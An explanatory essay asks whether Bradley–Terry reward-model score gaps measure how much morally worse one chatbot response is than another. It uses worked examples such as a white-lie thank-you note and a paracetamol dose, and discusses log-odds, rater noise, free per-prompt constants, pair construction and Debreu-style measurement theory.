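# Do Bradley–Terry reward-model score gaps measure how much worse one response is morally?

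## What the scores are and what "how much worse" could mean

A reward model assigns a single number to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on people's judgements of responses and use it mainly to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the most common kind of reward model is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two things. Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). Sports analysts use it to rate players and teams from win–loss records.

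Some developers ask raters for moral judgements, such as which of two answers is more harmful. The raters only choose between pairs, and the sizes of the gaps between scores come from a formula. The scores can still be mistaken for a measure of how morally bad each response is. If three responses to one prompt score 5, 3 and −1, for example, a reader might conclude that the drop from 3 to −1 is twice as bad as the drop from 5 to 3.

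### From choices to scores

The scores come from comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a language model and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate "red-teaming" task, the workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. Workers could also state how strong their preference was. The team discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted each of the rest as a win of equal weight, however strong the preference. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labellers to rank between four and nine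 responses at a time and split each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons.

To get from choices to numbers, the Bradley–Terry model gives each response a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance of choosing A over B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the usual form:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

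This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Its only input is the score gap, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding ten to both scores does not change its output.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater in fact made:

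$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and to about 0.02 when it scores 4 points higher. When the chosen response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores strongly toward the opposite order.

Now suppose 100 raters judge one pair and 88 pick A. A wider gap lowers the loss on those 88 judgements and raises it on the other 12. The total loss is smallest when the formula gives A a probability of 88%, which happens at a gap of about 2. If a larger share of raters picked B, the best-fitting gap would be smaller. In practice, hardly any pair gets 100 judgements. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that developers usually compare each response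 with another only once. The reward model therefore has to combine evidence from responses with similar features, much as a sports analyst estimates a new team's ability from its line-up and funding.

### A gap is a log-odds

Turning the formula round gives the gap its exact meaning:

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a choice divided by the chance of its opposite. Ouyang and colleagues describe the difference between two rewards in just these terms. Some values:

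| Score gap | Chance that a rater picks the higher-scored response | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 99 to 1 |

Each extra unit of score gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the percentage rises more slowly as it approaches 100. Going from a gap of 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 adds only ten. To give a sense of a typical gap, the labellers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and the labellers chose independently, that would correspond to a choice frequency (the share of judgements in which one item of a pair is picked over the other) of 84% and a gap of roughly 1.6.

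Elo chess ratings use the same curve as Bradley–Terry scores but in different units. Bai and colleagues convert one unit of reward-model score into about 174 Elo points. A rating lead predicts how often the stronger player wins but not how decisively, because a checkmate in twelve moves and a win on the clock after five hours count as the same result.

The percentages in the table are predictions and can be wrong. Bai and colleagues compared gaps with actual choices on pairs held back from training. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the predicted and observed shares matched. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, and their calibration got worse at high scores. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats openly available reward models as possibly overconfident and corrects their predictions before using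 them. It groups pairs with similar predicted probabilities and replaces those probabilities with the share of raters' choices observed in each group. Anyone reading a gap as a choice frequency should run a similar check on their own data, because a gap of 4 from an overconfident model may correspond to a frequency well below 98%.

### Ordinal and interval scales

Whether "twice as large" means anything depends on what type of scale the numbers form. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) defines an ordinal scale as one that carries only an order. His example is the hardness of minerals. Finishing places in a race are a more familiar one. The third-place runner finished behind the second, but the places don't show whether the gap was a stride or a minute. Relabeling the first three places as 1, 4 and 9 would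 lose no information.

An interval scale (also called a cardinal scale) lets us compare the sizes of differences, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. But warming from 30 to 60 degrees is twice the change of warming from 30 to 45, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the two rises are 54 and 27 degrees.

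Stevens explains that people mark off equal intervals of temperature by noting equal volumes of expansion. For reward models, two score gaps are equal when raters choose the higher-scored response equally often. The scores therefore form an interval scale of log-odds, on which a gap of 4 is exactly twice a gap of 2. This does not make them an interval scale of moral badness, which would need a separate way of establishing that two moral differences are the same size. The usual terms make this easy to miss. Fang and colleagues use the standard statistical names, "strength" for $p$ and "utility" for $r$, which both suggest more than a tendency to win comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, more plainly calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

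### Three things "strength" might mean

Suppose a reward model trained on moral comparisons scores two pairs of responses. In the white-lie pair, the user wants a thank-you note for an ugly sweater from an aunt. One response says the user adores the sweater, while the other thanks the aunt warmly without mentioning how it looks. In the medicine pair, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler. One response gives the adult dose, while the other tells the parent to go by the child's weight and the label, and to call a pharmacist if in doubt. The model scores the better response higher by 2 in the white-lie pair and by 4 in the medicine pair.

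"Stronger" could mean that people pick the better response more reliably. The gaps translate directly into this choice frequency, which is 88% for silence over the white lie and 98% for the sound advice over the dangerous dose. The frequency depends on who the raters are and what they are asked. If the instructions told raters to put honesty above everything, nearly all of them might choose silence over the white lie, and the gap could rise to 4 without anyone thinking the lie was worse than before.

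"Stronger" could also mean that a judge thinks the worse response is worse by a larger amount. This strength of moral preference can differ enormously between pairs that raters decide with equal ease. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake to replacing dangerous health advice with accurate information. Raters would pick the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry fit would treat the two improvements as equally important. To measure the size of the difference, they asked labellers how much they would pay to swap the worse response for the better one. The labelled value was 6.34 for a pair in which one response properly answered a question about data structures and the other was a bare error message. It was 0.13 for two accurate accounts of the nuclear family that differed mostly in formality.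 A dataset of plain choices would record each of these as one win. Willingness to pay measures importance in general and may not track moral importance in particular, but it shows that a judge can have a view about the size of a difference that a choice between two responses doesn't record.

Finally, one response may be worse by more according to a moral theory, whatever the raters think. Hurka (2019) observes in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* that we ordinarily think murder is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise, and attach more guilt, blame and punishment to it. On a theory that counts only harm, the risk to the toddler's liver might be thousands of times worse than an aunt's mistaken belief about a sweater. The gap would be smaller on a theory that treats lying as grave in itself. Philosophers call a number for how strongly a moral theory favours an option its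 choiceworthiness. A theory need not supply such numbers. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has one chapter on theories that only rank options and another on theories with an interval scale. Raters can also be wrong according to a moral theory. Someone who does not know that paracetamol can poison a child may think both answers are helpful and see only that a number differs.

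### Given gaps of 2 and 4

If a reward model gives a gap of 2 for the white-lie pair and 4 for the medicine pair, its user can infer the order within each pair, to the extent that the model predicts raters well. If the model is also calibrated, the user can infer how often raters would agree with that order. Raters should dissent in 12% of judgements on the white-lie pair and 1.8% on the medicine pair, so dissent should be between six and seven times rarer for the medicine. Only the log-odds of agreement double between the two pairs. The percentages do not double, and the odds are 7.4 to 1 for the white lie and 55 to 1 for the medicine.

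We need a further premise to conclude that the dangerous dose is worse than its alternative by twice as much as the white lie is worse than silence. That premise must link how often people choose one response over the other to how strongly they judge it to be better, and it will depend on how much noise there is in their choices. To draw a conclusion about what a moral theory implies, we must also assume that the judges' sense of proportion matches the theory's.

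A developer who samples several answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only their order, and Sun and colleagues argue for this reason that a reward model need only preserve the correct ranking. The sizes of the gaps matter when scores are added or averaged. RLHF trains a chatbot to raise its average score over many prompts, and Stevens allowed averages only from the interval scale upwards. Suppose a training update replaces three white lies with tactful silence and, on a fourth prompt, replaces the sound advice about paracetamol with the adult dose. The update gains 2 points on each of the first three prompts and loses 4 on the fourth, so the average rises and training favours the change.

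Weighing harm against helpfulness within a single response raises the same difficulty. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) scores helpfulness and harmfulness with separate models, and anyone who combines two such scores has to decide how much helpfulness a unit of harm should cancel. Bai and colleagues used the score directly as the training reward, though they conceded that there was "no good reason" to do so. They expected that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the model's worst outputs. Weighing rival moral theories also requires knowing the sizes of moral differences. The rule that MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* applies when every theory measures choiceworthiness on an interval scale and the theories' units are comparable.

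## Checking what fixes the zero and the unit of the scores

The freezing point of water fixes the zero of the Celsius scale, and the interval between freezing and boiling fixes the size of a degree. Reward-model scores have no such fixed points. The comparisons don't determine the zero, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The unit depends on how noisy the judgements were and, in practice, on how the developer trained the model and assembled the response pairs.

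### A free constant for every prompt

Suppose a reward model gives the tactful thank-you note a score of 1 and the white lie −1, and gives the sound paracetamol advice 3 and the adult dose −1. The white lie and the adult dose have the same score, but this doesn't show that they are equally bad. Adding 6 to both paracetamol scores makes them 9 and 5. The gap is still 4, so the model predicts the same choices and has the same training loss, but the adult dose now scores 4 points higher than the tactful note. Raters never compared a thank-you note with a paracetamol answer, so their judgements fit both sets of scores equally well.

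In symbols, write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response A to prompt $x$, and let $c(x)$ be any number that depends only on the prompt. Adding $c(x)$ to both scores gives

$$[r(x,A)+c(x)]-[r(x,B)+c(x)] = r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

Adding one constant to every score is the special case in which $c(x)$ is the same for all prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that such shifts do not change the Bradley–Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking within each prompt.

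A trained network scores every prompt with one set of parameters, which sets the constants as a by-product. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined six openly available reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings, using HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated chatbot responses. Between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores lay between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For the human ratings of those responses, the share was about zero. The constants also make fixed cut-offs unreliable. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept the top 30% of responses in one half of an older dataset, HelpSteer, kept 46–60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. Part of that increase could reflect a real difference in quality between the datasets, but if every response below a fixed score is flagged, the share flagged will probably change somewhat from one dataset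 to another.

However, the constants evidently carry some information about which prompts have better answers. In another test, the same researchers subtracted from each score the average score of some reference answers to the same prompt. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but it made the scores worse at picking good responses from the whole pool. The average human rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The constants probably carry this information because features that make a response lose comparisons on one prompt, such as incoherence, also lower scores on other prompts.

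A developer who wants to fix the constants deliberately needs something other than choices between responses to the same prompt. A loss that penalises the distance between a score and a human rating penalises a wrong constant, and harmful-or-harmless labels can also fix the zero. Someone who compares only score gaps can ignore the constants, because they cancel, but the unit is harder to eliminate.

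### Noise sets the unit

The unit becomes visible when we derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a random-utility model, in which people choose whatever seems best to them at the moment but perceive value with some error. Let response A have the value $v_A$ for a rater. On a given occasion the rater perceives $v_A + T\varepsilon_A$, where $\varepsilon_A$ is a random error and $T$ is the size of the noise. The rater picks A when it seems better than B:

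$$v_A + T\varepsilon_A > v_B + T\varepsilon_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A < \frac{v_A-v_B}{T}$$

If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution. The chance of picking A is then the logistic function of $(v_A-v_B)/T$. Setting this beside the Bradley–Terry formula gives

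$$r_A-r_B=\frac{v_A-v_B}{T}$$

The learned gap is the true difference divided by the noise scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) obtains the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one by setting the noise scale to 1, which makes it the unit of the scores.

Suppose a user asks how to end a friendship. One reply suggests an honest conversation and the other suggests spreading a rumour. Careful raters pick the honest conversation 90% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.2. If we set their noise level $T$ to 1, the true difference is also 2.2. The developer then asks for twice as many judgements an hour, the raters start to skim, and $T$ doubles to 2. The learned gap falls to 2.2/2 = 1.1 and the choice frequency falls to 75%, although the raters think as badly of the rumour as before. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell whether the raters had become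 less careful or had come to see half as large a difference between the replies.

As Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, choices between two responses determine only the ratio of the value difference to the noise, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. If the noise $T$ were the same for all pairs, this would not affect claims about "twice as much", because doubling $T$ would halve every gap and preserve the ratios between gaps.

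The trouble starts when the noise differs between pairs. Khorasani and colleagues let it vary with the prompt, since an unclear request, for instance, leaves raters less certain what a good answer would be. Here is what the gaps of 2 and 4 from the white-lie and medicine pairs could then mean:

| Noise, white-lie pair | Noise, medicine pair | True difference, white-lie pair | True difference, medicine pair | Medicine difference relative to white-lie difference |
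|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | twice as large |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | equal |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 | half as large |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | four times as large |

All four rows predict the same choices, and a developer cannot estimate the noise separately for each prompt from ordinary data. Khorasani and colleagues point out that one comparison is not enough to identify a prompt's noise, and most prompts in their training data had only one pair of responses.

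Economists and marketing researchers faced this problem decades earlier, and Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described it in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993). A multinomial logit model predicts choices among several options, such as bus, train and car, from features such as price and travel time. They explained that the fitted weight on each feature is the true weight multiplied by a scale parameter, which is larger when choices are less noisy. Two groups of travellers with identical tastes can therefore have different fitted weights. An analyst who compared these weights directly might conclude that one group cared less about price, even though its members had only chosen less consistently.

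Their remedy is to check first whether the two groups' weights are the same apart from a single multiplier. Only if they are should the analyst test whether the multiplier differs from 1, which would mean that one group's choices were noisier. The same check works for two reward models that have scored the same pairs. If one model's gaps are a constant multiple of the other's, a difference in noise is enough to explain the discrepancy. Davis, Burton and Kragt's *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* uses two choice experiments to show that reported weights change with arbitrary normalisation decisions, and gives examples of researchers misreading such weights.

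### Noise that differs within a prompt

Comparing gaps within one prompt removes differences in noise between prompts, but some pairs on the same prompt are harder to judge than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates pairs that are "hard because close" from pairs that are "hard because hidden". For example, a third answer to the paracetamol question might give the right dose for the child's weight but say to repeat it every two hours, which is far too often. Raters who skim might split almost evenly between this answer and the sound advice. The reward model would then learn a gap near zero, as if the two answers were nearly equally good. Adding more raters who skim would only measure that split more precisely. This is a serious weakness for moral comparisons, because a subtle harm can get a small gap when raters miss it, and it is dangerous because people miss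 it.

Noise also varies from judge to judge. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same true difference changed the log-odds six times as much for some participants as for others.

Unequal noise can even reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose raters pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but no set of scores can reproduce all three frequencies. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so A would have to score 2.4 above C, but the log-odds for A over C are only 0.4. If the three pairs are equally common, the best compromise sets C at 0, A at about 1.0 and B at about 1.1, so the model ranks B first.

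Xing looked for mismatches of this sort in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The mismatches made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the roughly 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and pooling many voters and prompts could also have produced it. Reversals are probably uncommon in data like these, but distorted gap sizes are harder to rule out.

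### One label per pair

The derivation above assumes that the model has learned the true choice frequencies. When many raters judge a pair and some disagree, the loss on that pair is lowest at a finite gap. When a pair has only one judgement, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it.

A single label also contains almost no information about the size of the difference. In the tilted-bar experiment, the experimenters knew the true difference on every trial. Xing calculates that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

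Something else must therefore stop the gap from growing. One candidate is regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameters or outputs. For example, if we add a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the gap to the loss, the total is smallest at a gap of about 1.6. Reducing the penalty to 0.005 times the square roughly doubles that gap, to about 3.4, even though the label is the same.

Regularisation can also determine which of the two scores moves. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) note in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that one can correct a misordered pair by raising the preferred option's score or by lowering the other's. Their method adds a penalty that favours lowering the other's. Both repairs could produce the same gap within the pair, but they would leave different gaps between those options and any third option.

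Training length also affects the gaps, since each further pass through the data can widen them, and no stopping point is obviously correct. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. Two passes gave 74.2% accuracy on held-out pairs and three gave 70.9%. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, three passes did slightly better, at 52.6% against 51.1%. A developer could reasonably choose two passes or three, and the choice would probably change the gaps.

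The last influence is generalisation from other pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that standard RLHF relies on it entirely to learn how strong a preference is. Suppose the training data contain hundreds of pairs in which one answer is blunt and the other is gentle, and raters disagree about many of them. The network cannot use the same features to score every winner far above the loser, so the gaps settle near the log-odds for pairs of that kind. This explains how the helpfulness models of Bai and colleagues could be well calibrated. Generalisation constrains the gap much less when a moral case resembles little else in the data, and the gap may then depend mostly on regularisation and luck.

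When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with the same settings, the new models reversed the order of 15–19% of pairs. Those models had learned from ratings, which contain more information than single choices about how much better one response is than another. There is little reason to expect gaps learned from single choices to be more stable.

### How the pairs were made

Some datasets involve no rater choosing between two responses. A developer might ask one model for good answers and another for bad ones, and record each good answer as the winner over a bad one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a Bradley–Terry fit learns in this case. Let $p_+(A)$ be the chance that the source of winners produces response A to a given prompt, and $p_-(A)$ the chance that the source of losers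 does. If the draws are independent, A appears as the winner over B with probability $p_+(A)\,p_-(B)$, and B appears as the winner over A with probability $p_+(B)\,p_-(A)$. The log-odds are therefore

$$r_A-r_B=\log\frac{p_+(A)}{p_-(A)}-\log\frac{p_+(B)}{p_-(B)}$$

A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winning responses to its frequency among losing ones, plus a constant that can be set freely for each prompt.

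For example, suppose the sound paracetamol advice makes up 40% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, while the adult dose makes up 1% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. The gap is log 8 − log 0.05, or about 5.1. If the developer switches to a source of bad answers that gives the adult dose 80% of the time, and the other three percentages stay the same, the gap rises to 6.5, even though the adult dose is no more dangerous than before.

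This result does not undermine the noise derivation when a developer shows two responses to a rater and records the choice, because the log-odds for that pair come from the rater, however often the pair appears. But the choice of data affects what a network learns. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same simple type of reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four on one common set. The average gap ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. The version trained on Bai and colleagues' data had a larger average gap than one trained on Reddit posts (10.8 against 8.8) but lower accuracy (74% against 78%). Gaps of this size would mean near-unanimous choices if they were log-odds, yet the models misordered 18% to 26% of the test pairs.

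The effect of pair construction is especially clear in best-of-N data. Here a developer samples N responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best, which becomes the winner. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar first analyse a version in which the loser is a separate random draw. Let $F_A$ be the share of the model's possible responses that are no better than A. For A to be the best of N, the other N − 1 draws must all be worse. When no single response is common, A is therefore about $N F_A^{N-1}$ times as frequent among winners as among losers. The formula for the log ratio then gives

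$$r_A-r_B\approx (N-1)\log\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

The gap grows linearly with N. Between a response better than 90% of the alternatives and one better than 45% of them, the gap is about 0.7 when N is 2, 2.1 when N is 4, 4.9 when N is 8 and 10.4 when N is 16.

The judge in this analysis never errs, so rater noise doesn't affect the gaps. The gap between two responses depends on their places in the ranking and how many responses fall between them, not on how much better one is. If the chatbot writes more mediocre answers that rank between a harmful reply and a good one, the gap between those two will usually widen. In practice, developers often take the loser from the same batch of N. The better response then wins every comparison, and the loss again has no finite minimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the model class limits how extreme scores can become, the gaps approach those of the simpler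 version as N grows.

### Which comparisons survive

The checklist assumes that the developer has checked the gaps against held-out choices, so that they do predict choice frequencies.

| Comparison | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Two gaps on one prompt, from one rater pool and one training run | Yes, as a ratio of log-odds. As a ratio of value differences, only if both pairs were equally noisy to judge. |
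| Gaps on two different prompts, from one rater pool and one training run | Yes, as a ratio of log-odds. The claim about value needs equal noise across the prompts, which is harder to defend. |
| Raw scores of responses to different prompts | No, unless ratings or harm labels have fixed each prompt's constant. |
| Gaps from two rater pools, or from one pool working under different conditions | Not directly. Score a shared set of pairs first, and rescale only if one set of gaps is a constant multiple of the other. |
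| Gaps from two training runs or two reward models | Not as raw numbers. Recalibrate each model on the same held-out choices, then compare the log-odds. |
| Gaps learned from data with different values of N, or different sources of winners and losers | No. The way the developer built the pairs can change the gap when the responses and their values stay the same. |

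## Deciding whether choice frequency can stand for strength

People confuse small differences more often than large ones. Someone handed parcels of 1.0 and 1.1 kilograms will often misjudge which is heavier, but rarely will if the second weighs 2 kilograms. Moral comparisons may work the same way. A hasty reading can reverse a rater's choice when one reply seems only slightly crueller than the other, but it takes a much bigger error when one seems far crueller. If so, a higher choice frequency would indicate a larger difference, and a score gap would measure strength of moral preference as well as how reliably raters choose.

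The best case for reading score gaps as strength rests on an old idea from psychology, that choice frequency can measure strength. Gustav Fechner and later psychologists built scales of sensation from how often people notice differences, and L. L. Thurstone used choice frequencies to scale the seriousness of crimes. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) repeat an adage from that tradition that differences people notice equally often are equal, unless people notice them always or never.

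### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gerard Debreu worked out when choice frequencies behave like a scale of differences, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Write $P(A,B)$ for the share of judgements in which raters pick A over B. The aim is to give every response a number $u$, its utility, such that

$$P(A,B)\ge P(C,D)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(A)-u(B)\ge u(C)-u(D)$$

Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states two conditions that together guarantee such numbers. One is the quadruple condition, which applies to any four options. If raters pick A over B at least as often as C over D, they must also pick A over C at least as often as B over D. Any scale of differences requires this, because rearranging $u(A)-u(B)\ge u(C)-u(D)$ gives $u(A)-u(C)\ge u(B)-u(D)$. With utilities of 5, 2, 3 and 1 for A, B, C and D, the first inequality is 3 ≥ 2 and the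 second is 2 ≥ 1.

The other condition, solvability, requires that the options leave no gaps in choice frequency. If raters pick A over B 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, then for every frequency in between, such as 75%, there must be a response that they pick A over exactly that often. Davidson and Marschak's version of the theorem also requires $P(A,C)$ to vary continuously with $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,C)$.

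When these conditions hold, the choices determine the utilities on an interval scale, where only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. A few responses would not be enough to determine them. Suppose raters pick A over C most reliably, A over B less reliably, and B over C least reliably. If we set C at 0 and A at 1, B could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. More responses narrow this range because they let us find midpoints. A response M lies halfway between A and C if raters pick A over M exactly as often as they pick M over C.

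A developer can test a claim of "twice as much" without assuming a logistic curve by looking for a reply halfway between the two being compared. For the medicine pair, the Bradley–Terry gap of 4 implies that a halfway reply would lose to the sound advice 88% of the time and beat the adult dose 88% of the time. If a developer found such a reply, each half of the medicine difference would match the white-lie difference, where raters also prefer one reply 88% of the time.

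However, this last step compares two prompts. Raters never choose between responses to different prompts, so ordinary preference data can support the theorem's conditions only within a prompt. Comparing differences across two prompts still requires equal noise on both.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even when all the conditions hold, they concern only how often people choose one option over another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, object that preference differences appear nowhere in the axioms, so the theorem doesn't justify reading utility differences as strengths of preference. That reading is a further assumption about the people who made the choices.

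They also point out that such a scale is unique only if we have already decided to represent choices by differences. We could replace each utility $u$ with $e^u$ and represent the same choices by ratios. The Bradley–Terry model can be written either way, using differences in the score $r$ or ratios of the strength $p=e^r$. Responses with scores of 1, 3 and 5 are evenly spaced, but their strengths are about 2.7, 20 and 148. We cannot tell from choices alone which set of numbers is closer to how bad the responses seem.

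Suppose raters judge which of two pieces of bad advice would harm more people, and they confuse 10 victims with 12 as often as they confuse 100 with 120. The score gaps would be equal, even though the worse advice harms 2 more people in the first pair and 20 more in the second. A rater who cares about the number of victims would consider the second difference ten times as large.

Baccelli and Mongin go further and argue that it would be strange to attribute an ordering of preference differences to people whose choices vary, because theories of variable choice were developed for people who lack stable preferences or make mistakes in acting on them. This seems too strong for reward-model data, since a rater can firmly believe that one lie is much worse than another and still misread a reply.

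They are more hopeful about a different kind of choice, which Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed in 1955. Suppes and Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer and must decide whether to trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her decision directly compares two improvements. A developer could similarly show raters the white lie and the adult dose and ask which one they would rather replace with its better alternative. Their answer would compare the sizes of the two moral differences, regardless of how reliably they could spot the better reply in each pair.

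### An additivity test

The Bradley–Terry model makes a stronger claim than Debreu's theorem, because it specifies the curve that connects frequencies to differences. Since the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, the log-odds must add up:

$$\log\frac{P(A,C)}{P(C,A)}=\log\frac{P(A,B)}{P(B,A)}+\log\frac{P(B,C)}{P(C,B)}$$

Suppose a user has dented a parked car and nobody saw. Reply A tells the user to leave a note with a phone number, B says to drive off because insurance will pay, and C says to drive off because the owner may not notice. Raters pick A over B 90% of the time and B over C 55% of the time. The log-odds are 2.2 and 0.2, which add up to 2.4, so under the Bradley–Terry model raters would pick A over C about 92% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since 9 to 1 times 11 to 9 is 11 to 1.

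A developer has to run this test on the raters' own choices. The reward model's scores will always pass, because differences between numbers add up whether or not the raters' log-odds do. The test also needs a lot of data. An observed 85% for A over C would be compatible with chance error if there were 100 judgements on each of the three pairs, but would count clearly against the Bradley–Terry model if there were 1,000 on each.

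*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) collects three experiments we can try the test on. In one, people judged the areas of rectangles. In another, students chose between simple lotteries, and in the third, female túngara frogs chose between recorded mating calls.

| Choices | A over B | B over C | Predicted A over C | Observed A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of two rectangles | 85% | 50% | 85% | 67% |
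| Lotteries | 95% | 50% | 95% | 78% |
| Frog mating calls | 63% | 84% | 90% | 69% |

All three fail by a wide margin, but none involves moral judgement. The lottery experiment also used carefully chosen options, which can make failures more visible than in a random sample of responses. Xing found much smaller departures in Chatbot Arena votes. Developers should therefore test their own data rather than assume either result.

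Passing the test would show that log-odds work well as a scale of how easily raters tell replies apart, but not that they measure how much worse one reply is. If we replaced the logistic curve with the slightly different one that comes from normally distributed errors, the prediction for the dented car would still be 92%.

### Obvious flaws, trivial and grave

The main objection to treating score gaps as a measure of strength is that a flaw can be easy to spot without being serious. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a spelling mistake and dangerous health advice both get large gaps for this reason. They also found that Bradley–Terry estimates were poor predictors of labellers' willingness to pay.

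Davidson and Marschak had noticed the same difficulty with money. People always choose 6 cents over 5 cents and always choose $5,000 over nothing. If equal frequencies meant equal differences, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000, which they call "intuitively absurd". They suggested excluding choices that people make with certainty, but did not work out how to change the theorem's conditions to allow for this. Ryan describes a related failing of models based on utility differences, which do not explain why people so rarely choose an option that is plainly worse in some respect and better in none. A reply that differs from another only in having a spelling mistake is such an option.

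Excluding frequencies of exactly 100% would not help much, because the gap also depends on rare errors when the frequency is close to 100%. A frequency of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, 99.9% to 6.9 and 99.99% to 9.2. If raters press the wrong button once in every hundred judgements, no true choice frequency can exceed 99%, however terrible the worse response is. Errors can even give the less harmful response the larger gap. Suppose one rater in 200 overlooks the spelling mistake, while one in 50 does not know that the recommended dose is dangerous. The gap is then 5.3 for the spelling mistake and 3.9 for the dose.

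A defender could reply that we should measure a large difference in small steps. We could compare the correct dose with one 10% too high, then that dose with one 20% too high, and so on, and add up the log-odds. Davidson and Marschak's conditions rely on the same idea, because they require that a chain of equal, smaller steps can span any difference. The total for the dangerous dose might then far exceed the gap for one spelling mistake.

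Adding up steps removes the ceiling that slips impose, but the number of steps still depends on how finely people can discriminate. Readers could probably tell apart pages with one, three, ten and thirty spelling mistakes, and the log-odds along that chain would also add up to a large total. The defender needs a reason to think that a just-noticeable step in spelling matters as much as a just-noticeable step in danger.

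### When some pairs are easier to compare

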